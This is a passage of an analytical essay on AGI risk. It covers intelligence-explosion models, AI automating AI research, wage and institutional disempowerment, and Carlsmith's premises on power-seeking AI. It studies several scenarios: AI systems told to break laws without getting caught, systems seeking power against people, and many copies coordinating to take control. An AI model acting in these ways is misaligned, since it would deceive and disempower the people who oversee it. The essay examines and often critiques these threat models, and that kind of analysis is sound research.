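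Limits on computation also weaken without any great discovery, because existing methods keep getting more efficient. The usual estimate is that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls about threefold each year. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a yearly fall of 16-fold to 60-fold for models from 2023 to 2025. After two years, matching a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 10²⁵ FLOP at the threefold rate and 3 × 10²² FLOP at the 60-fold rate. The higher figures describe how quickly followers catch up with what leaders have already done, so they are a better guide to how soon a threshold goes out of date than to how fast the leaders are advancing.

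Small groups have made important discoveries in AI before. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a neural network for about a week on two gaming graphics cards and won the main image-recognition contest with an error rate of 15%, against 26% for the runner-up. In 2017 eight researchers, most of them at Google, introduced the transformer after training their largest version for three and a half days on eight chips. But it took another three years for OpenAI to produce GPT-3, a transformer trained with vastly more computation. For Byrnes's scenario to happen, the next discovery would have to skip most of this period of scaling up.

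### Do valuable technologies jump?

Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, gave the best-known case for gradual progress in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argued that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one. It would still be worth a lot of money, so many people would already be using and improving it. AGI would then arrive in a world that slightly weaker AI had already transformed.

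Christiano turned this into a forecast that world output would double over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubled. World output currently takes more than 20 years to double, and doubling in four years means growing about 19% a year. His "slow takeoff" would therefore be extremely fast by historical standards, but everyone would notice it.

In 2020 Katja Grace and her colleagues at the research group AI Impacts published a study that looked for sudden jumps in nearly 40 technological trends. They called a jump large if it exceeded a century of progress at the earlier rate, and ten events clearly qualified. These included the first transatlantic telegraph in 1858, the discovery in 1987 of a material that superconducts at a much higher temperature than earlier ones, and nuclear weapons. They chose many of the trends because somebody suspected a jump,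 so jumps are rarer among technologies in general.

Nuclear weapons increased the energy released per kilogram of explosive by about as much as 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate would have. But AI Impacts found no clear jump in energy per dollar, because the early bombs were so expensive. This fits Christiano's argument, which is about economic value, though it also exposes a weakness in that argument, because one aircraft could now destroy a city, whatever the bomb cost. If the most dangerous abilities of an AI system aren't the ones customers pay for, AI could suddenly become more dangerous while revenue grows gradually.

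In his main reply to Christiano, Byrnes asks what would slow AGI down. He argues that for progress to be gradual, some bottleneck must let a system do impressive work while keeping it well below superintelligence for years. Christiano could answer that developers would use easy improvements, such as more speed or more copies, early on to make up for a weak algorithm. Byrnes accepts that this may be true of any one improvement, but he says something must still be the bottleneck, and he can't see what.

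He also thinks language models are a misleading precedent. They became useful early because they imitate human writing, and he expects it to be hard for them to go far beyond it. He compares brain-like AGI to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that started with only the rules of chess and overtook the strongest existing program after about four hours of training. For a system that learns from scratch, he thinks most of the difficulty is in reaching human level, and he expects going further to be easy.

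AlphaZero is good evidence that a training run can pass through the human range quickly, but weaker evidence that a research programme can, because when it was trained, chess programs had been better than every human for years and DeepMind had already spent years on Go. Chess also gives an exact result after every game, but founding a company or choosing a research topic doesn't give such clear feedback. The historical record makes a sudden jump unlikely in any given year, but it doesn't justify ignoring the possibility.

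### When AI systems do AI research

Byrnes's scenario doesn't require AI to improve itself. He thinks the critical part is already over by the time an AI system is excellent at AI research. Good instead saw self-improvement as the critical part, reasoning that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, so "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

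Good's "unquestionably" is too strong, because the next improvement might be much harder for the better machine to make. In farming, drug development and computer chips, companies have needed more and more researchers to progress at the same rate, because they find the easy ideas first. Good's conclusion follows only if the machine researchers multiply, or improve, faster than the problems get harder.

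Economists model this race with a number called *r*. Suppose AI systems do all the research, and the number of chips stays fixed. Doubling the efficiency of the software then lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. If each doubling of the total research effort so far yields *r* doublings of software efficiency, then for efficiency to double again, total effort must grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much effort as the one before, but twice as many researchers are available to do it. If *T*ₙ is the time the *n*th doubling takes:

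$$T_{n+1}=T_n\times\frac{2^{1/r}}{2}$$

When *r* is 1, every doubling takes the same time. Doublings get faster when *r* is above 1 and slower when it is below 1. The table shows this for a first doubling of eight months, which is close to recent estimates for language models.

| | *r* = 0.75 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st doubling | 8 months | 8 months | 8 months |
| 4th doubling | 16 months | 8 months | 4 months |
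| 7th doubling | 32 months | 8 months | 2 months |
| 10th doubling | 64 months | 8 months | 1 month |
| All ten (about a thousandfold gain) | 23 years | 6.7 years | 2.9 years |

With *r* at 1.5, infinitely many doublings would take only 39 months, so the formula predicts that software would be infinitely efficient by then. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anybody in the field believes this would happen, and he traces much of the problem to treating improvement as continuous. In practice, AI systems have to finish one round of improvement before they can use the results in the next. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. He proves that, however much each round adds, capability can't become infinite in a finite time unless the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough.

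Training a leading model can take three months or more, so a newly trained model couldn't deliver the tenth doubling in a month. Developers can partly get around this by improving a model after its main training, but that takes time too.

But a minimum generation time doesn't make the process safe. In one of Ord's examples, each round adds the square of the current capability. Starting from 2, capability rises to 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than 3 million. At three months a round, that takes a year. These units are arbitrary and real gains might be nothing like this, but the example shows that growth can be this fast without capability ever becoming infinite. Ord thinks that if growth from self-improvement is faster than exponential, it will by default be of this finite kind.

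### Why more researchers may not be enough

The table assumes that researchers can use ever more labour without more chips. But AI researchers test their ideas with experiments, which need chips. Epoch AI estimates that about 90% of the computation OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went on experiments and other work besides the final training of its products. If a company doubles its AI workforce without buying more chips, each worker gets half as much computation for experiments.

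A rule from computer engineering called Amdahl's law sets a limit on the gain. If a fraction *p* of a job becomes instantaneous and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job speeds up by:

$$\frac{1}{1-p}$$

Automating 90% of a research project would make it at most ten times as fast. If half of a project's time is spent waiting for experiments, an unlimited supply of free researchers could at most double its speed.

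AI researchers might escape this limit by choosing better experiments or running smaller ones. In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data on AI companies' spending to estimate how far labour can replace computation. Their results depend on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. If they do, the data suggest that software improvements alone can't produce an intelligence explosion. The scaling laws give some reason to think small experiments can be useful, since researchers used results from smaller models to predict the errors of larger ones.

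*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason for pessimism. An earlier estimate was that better algorithms had made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's team removed important innovations from small models one at a time to measure how much each contributed, and could account for less than a tenfold gain. They estimated from other studies that the innovations they hadn't tested would multiply that gain by less than ten. In its summary, MIT FutureTech attributes most of the gains to innovations that help more as models get larger. The switch to transformers was the most important of these. Researchers who tried such an idea only on a small model would have seen little of its benefit.

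DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, shows that better algorithms can help make up for scarce chips. Its final training run took 2.8 million GPU-hours, about one eleventh as many as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and on less powerful chips. Scale still matters, though, because DeepSeek's most important innovations work best at large scale, according to Epoch AI.

This makes any estimate of *r* from past data suspect. Researchers made those gains while their supply of computation was growing rapidly, but the model treats the gains as the result of their effort. If the added computation caused much of the improvement, *r* would be lower in a world where only the number of researchers grows. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that the finding could support either side of the dispute, depending on the rest of one's model. AI companies already have huge data centres,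 after all, and AI researchers might find many more innovations that work at that scale.

### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence for what would happen after full automation. It has 22 authors, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of deep learning, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They rely on estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill that put *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. They calculate that if *r* stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, AI research would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

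In the table above, the same tenfold increase in speed takes nearly three years when *r* = 1.5, so the timing is sensitive to *r* and to how fast progress is at the start. Chan and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and mixed, and they conclude that a software-driven explosion is possible, not that it is probable.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether AI is already strong enough to make progress accelerate by itself, without more people or chips. In their model it is if:

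$$\text{return to research}\times\text{research gain}\times\text{capability gain}>1$$

- The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so they set it to 1.
- The research gain is how much research productivity rises when an AI model's score goes up by one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests.
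- The capability gain is how strongly better algorithms raise that score. They estimate it at 6.5.

The research gain therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7. The estimate of the actual gain starts with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made software engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic employees have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point (1.09^16 ≈ 4), which is below the 15% threshold.

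The employees estimated their own productivity, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high. Technical workers in METR's survey reported their own productivity gains as 1.4 to 2 times, and even a twofold gain would be only about 4% per point.

The threshold is just as uncertain. If the return to research were 1.9, the top of Ho and Whitfill's range, the threshold would fall to about 8%, and the 9% estimate would pass it. There could also have been a recent increase that the average doesn't show. If the whole fourfold gain came with the last eight points, the gain would be 19% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the feedback is getting stronger. Based on their calculation, the best guess is that it hasn't passed the threshold yet, but a modest error would be enough to change that conclusion.

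Acceleration could also stop soon after it starts. Suppose training a model requires two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI makes that one free, the total cost falls only by half. Cunningham and colleagues expect such growth spurts because AI will probably be better at some parts of the work than others, especially parts with results that are easy to check. For the same reason, AI systems might quickly get better at optimising algorithms without getting much better at most other work.

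AI companies publish the most direct evidence about automation, mostly about their own work. Anthropic uses its own models to rate its research and development work on a six-level scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. In September 2026 it reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the work, with people supervising only at a high level, up from less than 1% in February. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a November report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, collects the newer figures. Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 90% of the code it merges, and OpenAI says its research organisation uses 5.7 workdays of AI labour for every human workday.

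Even if these figures are accurate, they measure activity rather than progress. If 26% of the work took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast, by Amdahl's law. AI also helps with much of the other 74%, so the real gain could be larger, but the index doesn't measure it.

Anthropic had earlier reported no sustained doubling of its rate of progress, but by November, according to Pistillo and colleagues, it had announced that it might soon meet its own safety policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated" progress due to AI. They also cite a report by METR, which doesn't belong to any AI company. The report found that internal AI systems are probably helping Anthropic's models improve on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

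This is the best sign so far that AI is speeding up AI development. But the world's supply of AI computation has also been more than tripling each year, so AI researchers may account for only part of the speedup. Models also tend to improve fastest on well-specified tasks. One doubling of pace is compatible with any value of *r*, because it doesn't show whether another will follow.

Outside researchers have found that AI systems are much better at carrying out research than at producing results that experts accept. In July 2026 Kirgis and colleagues published two case studies in which agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on unpublished questions from machine-learning papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Chan and colleagues cite a more favourable case, in which an automated system produced a paper that passed peer review for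 a workshop at a leading conference, though workshops generally have lower standards than the conferences that host them. Neither study is large enough to support firm conclusions.

Forecasters disagree a good deal. In a METR pilot study in August 2025, experts and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) estimated the chance that growth in effective computation, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips, would become three times as fast by 2029. The median estimate was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters. In May 2026 Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor without help by the end of 2028. Pistillo and colleagues report that the leading companies expect to hand the whole process of building new AI systems over to AI in 2027 or 2028.

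These forecasts are partly about different things. Clark and the companies predict full automation, but progress could still fade afterwards if *r* is below 1. In February, Bengio and colleagues considered it plausible that progress up to 2030 would slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically.

### Klainerman on parts and processes

Klainerman accepts that AI systems have improved parts of their own machinery. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, proposes and tests changes to algorithms, including some used to train the language model it runs on. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its own coding software and tests the changes on programming problems. But he argues that improving parts under human direction is radically different from a process of improvement that keeps itself going.

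He compares this with attempts to create life from simple chemicals. Chemists have made many of the components, but they can't get them to sustain one another, and reactions that work in isolation may fail when other substances are present. A self-improving AI would similarly have to keep improving with only computing resources, power and data, without people continually redesigning it. He thinks nobody has come close to demonstrating this.

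He is right that nobody has demonstrated it, but the comparison with the origin of life isn't very good. Chemists are trying to build a first working system from parts that have never worked together. AI research already works as a whole, with people doing some of the jobs, and companies are replacing those people one job at a time. This is more like replacing the parts of a living cell, which is much easier. In 2010 Craig Venter's team put a synthetic bacterial genome into an existing cell, and the cell began to reproduce under the synthetic genome's control, although nobody could build a whole cell from scratch.

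Klainerman also sets a stricter standard than a sudden arrival requires. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether progress would accelerate with a fixed number of human researchers, which could happen even if those researchers remained essential. A process that needed a hundred people to keep it running wouldn't be self-sustaining in Klainerman's sense, but it could still produce years of progress in months.

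Klainerman's objection is stronger when he asks what the loss function would be for discovering calculus or quantum mechanics, since developers have no easy way to reward a new concept. This doesn't prove that training can't produce one, because humans discovered calculus even though evolution never selected for it. But if AI progress comes to depend on new concepts and only people can supply them, then people will limit its pace, however fast machines do everything else. In one recent Anthropic project, AI agents designed every experiment and people's only meaningful contribution was to set the direction, which is the job Klainerman would expect people to keep.

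Byrnes largely agrees with him about language models. He expects them to help researchers look for a better kind of AI, as programming tools do, but not to become autonomous researchers. If both of them are wrong about this, the two routes to a sudden arrival could combine. Language models doing AI research might discover the algorithm that needs little computing power, and the companies running those models would already own far more chips than they needed to use it.

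## How humans could lose their place without a revolt

AGI could displace people without any machine rebelling, however suddenly it arrives. Employers, governments and armies have always needed human thinking, and people have used that need to bargain for wages and political rights. If machines did the thinking better and for less money, people would have much less to bargain with, even if every machine did exactly what its owner wanted.

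Tivy calls organised general intelligence the niche in which humans thrive, and he expects them to lose it to automated industry. Many industries already use human labour only for judgement and flexibility, both of which AGI systems could supply. People would still be the legal owners, collect taxes and entitlements, and hold a few posts kept for them by custom, but they would no longer produce anything.

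He doubts that people could enforce such a settlement. Some hope to use superintelligent machines to control other ones. He compares this to relying on mercenaries, who eventually realise that they hold the decisive power. He thinks classes that can't enforce their position always disappear eventually, and that war speeds this up because it favours whoever does the work. His example is the bureaucracies that mobilised countries for the world wars and became the new regimes afterwards, whichever side had won. An automated industry also wouldn't need breathable air outside its factories, so it could keep running in an environment that had become deadly to people.

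"Always" is too strong. Britain's landed aristocracy lost most of its power to people who owned factories or worked in them, but many aristocratic families still have their estates. Russia's aristocrats did much worse after 1917. Retired people do no paid work and often live well in rich countries, but they can vote, and the workers who support them expect to grow old too. History gives much stronger support to the claim that a class loses power when it stops being useful than to Tivy's conclusion that humans are "destined for liquidation".

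### What an hour of work would pay

Suppose a bookkeeper charges $40 an hour, and an AI system can do an hour of her work equally well with 50 cents' worth of computation. Her clients have no reason to pay more than 50 cents for it, so competition pushes her wage towards 50 cents an hour.

Economists often reply that people would still have a comparative advantage in something. This is true, but comparative advantage determines which job a person does, not how much it pays. Suppose an AI system needs 50 cents of computation to replace an hour of a woman's bookkeeping and 5 cents to replace an hour of her engineering. She should work as a bookkeeper, because that saves ten times as much computation. But if she is paid what it would cost to replace her, she earns $4 for an eight-hour day. The World Bank's line for extreme poverty is $3 per person per day.

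The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo derives this kind of result formally. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, assumes that a finite amount of computation can do any kind of work and that the supply of computation keeps growing. If AI systems eventually do some of every kind of work, the wage of people with skill *s* tends towards:

$$W(s)=A\times \text{CEU}(s)$$

Here *A* is the price of a unit of computation, which equals the value of what one more unit can produce. CEU(*s*), for "compute-equivalent units", is the computation needed to replace a person with skill *s* in the most computationally demanding work they can do. For the bookkeeper, the product of the two is 50 cents an hour.

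Labour's share of all income can then be no larger than human brains' share of all computation. If a brain does 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, eight billion people do about 8 × 10²⁴. Restrepo puts the capacity of the world's computers at about 10²¹. If that capacity tripled every year, it would match the brains' in about eight years. Labour's share would then be at most half, and five years later at most 0.4%. The dates could be very different, since AGI might need much more or less computation than a brain.

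But a small share of income doesn't have to mean low wages. Computation is worth what it can earn in its best use. If other uses made it eighty times as valuable, the computation needed to replace the bookkeeper would cost $40 an hour, and her wage would recover.

Restrepo also argues that total wages would be higher than before AGI. If some workers moved to a zone without AGI and kept producing as before, they would earn their old wages there. In an efficient economy, moving them can't increase total output, so they must already have been producing, and earning, at least that much outside. The 50-cent wage is therefore more plausible for one occupation than for everyone at once. If every hour of human work sold for 50 cents, the bookkeeper could hire a hairdresser for 50 cents, and people could go on serving one another much as they do now.

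The argument fails if people in the zone need land or energy and have to compete with machines for it. They could trade haircuts at any wage, for example, but they would need land to grow food. Restrepo replies that AGI would help to expand the supply of such things, and that even if it didn't, the total of wages and rents wouldn't fall. However, people who rent land rather than own it could still end up worse off.

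*Discussion* (2025), Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian's published response to Restrepo, calls the benefits to workers "much less assured". Restrepo's comparison starts with an economy that has no computation, but today's economy is already partly automated, and workers could lose from the rest of the transition. Thompson et al. also think the owners of AGI companies could become powerful enough to pay workers less than they contribute.

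People might also pay extra for a human to do the work. Thompson and colleagues give the example of athletes, whose struggle is part of what spectators pay to see. Restrepo thinks enough computation could make up for the missing human touch in many other jobs, and asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist over a tireless team of superhuman ones. Both seem right about their examples. But customers need an income to pay for human work, so it can support most people only if most people get a share of the income from machines.

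Restrepo distinguishes "bottleneck" work, such as producing energy, from "supplementary" work, such as hospitality, which can stay the same size while the economy grows. AI systems eventually take on all the bottleneck work but may leave some supplementary work to people. Fortune (2026) reported this as an argument that most human work won't be automated, but Restrepo says only that much of today's work may never be. Even that wouldn't be good for wages, since people would keep those jobs by doing them for less than the computation would cost.

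Korinek and Suh simulated the transition in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). In their baseline AGI scenario, machines become able to do all the remaining tasks over 20 years. Wages grow slightly at first, then collapse before automation is complete. Output eventually grows by 18% a year. In another scenario, automation slows after the collapse, and wages recover as the economy accumulates capital and labour becomes scarce again. Korinek's *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) describes this as a race between automation, which pulls wages down, and the accumulation of machines and buildings that still need workers, which pushes wages up.

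People who own part of the machines would have an income whatever happened to wages. Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating computation as a public resource and sharing the returns. Either could make everybody rich, but the recipients would depend on a political promise of a kind that Tivy thinks they couldn't enforce.

### When institutions no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies the same reasoning to society as a whole. People influence institutions deliberately, for example by voting and striking, but institutions also serve people because institutions can't function without them. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence matters more than deliberate influence and is easy to overlook, because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

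In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Companies mostly produce what people want because people earn the money to buy it. If AI systems did the work and made the purchasing decisions, companies would produce to meet demands other than people's. Companies that insisted on human oversight would lose to faster competitors, and people would stop training for jobs they expected machines to take.

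States depend on people for taxes, soldiers and officials, and this has given rulers a reason to educate their subjects and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police, and they might refuse an order. A state that taxed AI companies and had automated police would have less need to please its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a state to countries that live off oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens.

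*Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on the output of AI models, takes the comparison with oil states too far by describing Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as states where most citizens live in abject poverty. This isn't true of Saudi Arabia or Oman, where the government has shared enough oil money to give most citizens a comfortable life but has given them very little political power. Norway also has a lot of oil, but it was already a democracy when it found the oil. The contrast with Norway suggests that people would keep more influence if they had strong institutions before the money arrived.

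Culture is the least obvious case. Ideas and customs used to need people to spread them, so those that destroyed their followers tended to die out too. AI systems can produce and pass on culture without depending on human survival. *Memetic Capture* (2026) adds that people might not notice the loss, because culture shapes the preferences they would use to judge it. But people often complain about cultural change and sometimes act on their complaints. In December 2025, for example, Australia banned children under 16 from major social media platforms.

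These losses could reinforce one another. If people lost their wages, they would turn to the state for an income, and the state would gain power over them just as it stopped needing their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues call this "shifting the burden".

In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Joshua Krook (2025) argues that even a benevolent AGI would be an existential threat. He compares it to a guardian who makes all of someone's decisions for their own good. Once AGI chose better than people did, he argues, deciding for oneself would be illogical, and people would gradually lose the ability to do it. But he also holds that no reward can compensate for losing autonomy, and if that is true, it would be logical to accept worse results to keep it.

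His worry about skills has some support. A 2025 study at four Polish clinics found that after doctors started using AI during colonoscopies, the share of examinations without AI in which they found precancerous growths fell from 28% to 22%, although the study wasn't a randomised trial. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) proposes a formal measure of such a loss. It takes what a person could originally have achieved without an AI adviser and subtracts what they can now expect to achieve, judging both by the goals they started with.

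*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude to measure how often the model risked distorting users' beliefs or values, or leading them to act against their values. This is a much milder problem than losing control of a civilisation, and the study found severe cases in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But users tended to rate the riskier conversations more highly, which suggests that customers won't reliably demand AI that protects their independence.

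### Competition among AI systems

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, explains how companies might hand over control to AI systems one reasonable step at a time. At first, staff check a system's work carefully. After months without a mistake, the company drops the checks to save money. Then it replaces detailed instructions with broad goals and gives the system a bank account and the power to hire and fire, while companies that refuse to do the same fall behind.

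Natural selection needs variation, some resemblance between one generation and the next, and differences in how fast the variants spread. Hendrycks argues that AI systems will meet all three conditions. In one of his examples, most companies tell their systems not to break the law, while less responsible ones tell them not to get caught. Systems given the second instruction have more options, so they do better and other companies copy them.

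A small advantage would be enough. Suppose 1% of AI systems had the looser instruction and their numbers grew 10% faster each month. After *n* months, the ratio of loose to strict systems would be:

$$\frac{1}{99}\times1.1^{n}$$

It would reach one to one after about 48 months.

Hendrycks defines selfishness so broadly that part of his conclusion follows from the definition. An AI system that takes over someone's job often counts as selfish, whether or not it intends anything. And as long as people choose which systems to copy, the process is more like breeding than natural selection. Farmers have bred cattle to be docile. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because buyers have good reason to reject a system that cheats them but less reason to reject one that cheats other people for them. Courts and regulators would have to make that unprofitable. (Whether such systems would also seek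 power for themselves is a separate question.)

### Resistance and slow adoption

Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks these scenarios leave out politics. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he criticises Kulveit and colleagues' account because every feedback loop in it makes the problem worse and society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He expects conflict, and he thinks the anticipation of superintelligence could cause major upheaval before anyone builds it.

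Workers have already fought automation with some success. Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts went on strike in 2024, and their next contract limited automation. But they won because the ports couldn't operate without them. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, this kind of resistance works only while employers still need people, so whether people resist early matters a great deal. Jedlička gives good reasons to expect that people would resist, but not that they would succeed.

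*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is the best-known reply to predictions of rapid upheaval. They expect AI to change the world about as much as electricity did, and about as slowly. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity, because owners had to redesign them around many small motors instead of one large steam engine. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that hospitals, banks and courts will also have to reorganise their work, and establish that AI is reliable enough. Meanwhile, they expect people's jobs to shift towards deciding what AI systems should do and supervising them, much as factory workers moved from manual work to operating machines.

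Narayanan and Kapoor also deny that competition always rewards recklessness. In self-driving cars, Waymo was relatively cautious and has expanded, while Cruise lost its California permits after an accident and later closed its robotaxi business. This is a fair answer to Hendrycks for products whose failures are public, but it is less convincing where the harm is hard to see or where governments want the technology for war.

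In a follow-up guide in September 2025, they argued that having access to AI shouldn't count as adopting it. Nearly a year after OpenAI introduced its reasoning models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users used one on a given day. That November, they and several *AI 2027* writers published a list of points they agreed on, including that a sufficiently strong form of AGI would not be a normal technology if companies developed and deployed it soon.

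That concession greatly narrows the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly doubt that machines will soon do everything people do, including supervision. If they are right, people will keep their bargaining power for a long time. But if machines do become better supervisors than people, slow adoption only postpones the problem, though a few extra decades would help anyone trying to write better laws. AI companies, which already use AI to write most of their code, are also adopting it much faster than hospitals are.

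### What employment figures show so far

There is little sign of mass displacement yet. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, from February 2026, Bengio and colleagues concluded that early evidence showed no effect on overall employment, but some signs of falling demand for young workers in exposed occupations such as writing. They estimated that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week, though in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America probably fewer than one person in ten used AI. These figures don't measure how much work AI has taken over, because they include people who only ask a chatbot for a recipe.

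In March 2026 two economists at Anthropic, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, found no systematic rise in unemployment since late 2022 among American workers in the jobs most exposed to AI. They did find tentative evidence that companies had slowed their hiring of young people into those jobs. Unemployment figures can miss such a slowdown, because a graduate who gives up looking for work doesn't count as unemployed.

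Earlier studies had mixed results. Using American payroll records, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported in August 2025 that employment among 22-to-25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones. AI may not be the only cause, since higher interest rates and earlier overhiring also hurt technology companies. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard studied 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations and found no significant effect of chatbots on earnings or hours, and could rule out average effects larger than 1%. Their data ended in 2024, before companies had capable AI agents.

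These findings are evidence against the claim that AI has already made people redundant, but only weak evidence about what AGI would do. Current models do poorly at tasks that require judgement, so employers still need people for those. In Korinek and Suh's baseline scenario, wages rise before they collapse, so healthy wages now would not rule out a later collapse.

### When losing influence becomes an existential catastrophe

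*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people might remain numerous and prosperous after permanently losing their influence. That loss could still be an existential catastrophe, whereas poverty isn't one if people can recover from it.

Kulveit and colleagues explain fairly well why a complete loss of influence might be permanent. Powerless groups have often won rights because others depended on them. In Montgomery, Alabama, Black passengers, who were most of the bus company's customers, hurt the company by boycotting its buses for over a year from 1955. A population with nothing to withhold couldn't do the same, and automated police would make revolt much harder.

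Kulveit and colleagues' case is weaker for the period before that, when people still own companies, run governments and can see what is happening. If alignment worked, people could ask their AI advisers whether they were losing control, and get an honest answer. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that each adviser serves its own client. Good sonar helps a fishing crew find fish, but it doesn't stop the whole fleet from overfishing. The problem is real, but fleets sometimes agree on quotas. The argument shows that permanent disempowerment could happen without a revolt, but not that people would be unable to coordinate against it.

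Extinction requires even more. Without hostility, it would most likely happen because the machines' owners, or the machines themselves, outbid people for land and energy, or because industry ruins the environment. Energy use gives a rough idea of how large that industry could become. People now use about 20 terawatts, and the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. If energy use grew by 18% a year, as output does in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, it would reach a tenth of that amount in about 39 years. At that level, if the energy came from nuclear fusion, the waste heat alone would have around six times the warming effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air.

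Output can grow without energy use growing as fast, solar power would add much less heat, and some industry could move into space. Industrial growth could cause extinction this way only if somebody kept building for years after the damage had become obvious and people had already lost the power to stop them.

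## How automated thinkers could take control

People could also lose power because AI systems take it from them. In this version of step 4, AI systems pursue goals that nobody intended, people get in the way, and the systems win the resulting conflict. A goal here is an outcome that a system steers towards in many situations. The system must have a goal that makes taking power worthwhile and be strong enough to succeed, but it doesn't need to have feelings or hate anyone.

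### Copies, speed and coordination

A single machine as clever as a person would be about as dangerous as a clever person, but machines have advantages that people don't. Carlsmith (2021) notes in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while chips run at about two billion cycles a second, and that optical signals travel about a million times faster than nerve signals. These figures describe components, so they don't mean that a machine would think millions of times faster. Developers can also copy a trained system exactly, and the copies might coordinate and share information much better than groups of people do.

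The chips that train a model can run copies of it afterwards. To train Grok 4 in 100 days, for example, the chips must do:

$$\frac{5\times10^{26}\ \text{FLOP}}{100\times86{,}400\ \text{s}}\approx5.8\times10^{19}\ \text{FLOP/s}$$

If a new model were as cheap to run at human speed as Aguirre estimates GPT-4 was, the same chips could run:

$$\frac{5.8\times10^{19}}{3\times10^{15}}\approx19{,}000\ \text{copies}$$

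The copies could work all week without a break, matching the hours of about 80,000 full-time workers. But if each copy needed 10²⁰ FLOP per second, Aguirre's much higher estimate for o3, the chips couldn't run even one at human speed. The number of copies therefore depends greatly on how much computation each one needs, although a company can also run more copies by using more chips than it needed for training.

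Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, notes that the usual argument omits this quantity. The world's AI systems probably couldn't take over if together they were only slightly more capable than the mathematician John von Neumann, but probably could if they were as capable as a million human civilisations. She notes that the Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years. That workforce is close to the 80,000 above, but most of its members built and ran factories, which software can't do without machines or human help. Most AI systems would also be busy with the work their owners gave them.

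### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's argument is about AI systems that have three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion. They make plans using a model of the world and carry them out. And they understand reasonably well what they could achieve by gaining power over people. Carlsmith estimated the probability of each of his premises by 2070, assuming that the earlier ones were true:

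| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| 3. It is much harder to build systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over a trillion dollars of damage | 65% |
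| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying them gives the chance that all six are true:

$$0.65\times0.80\times0.40\times0.65\times0.40\times0.95\approx0.05$$

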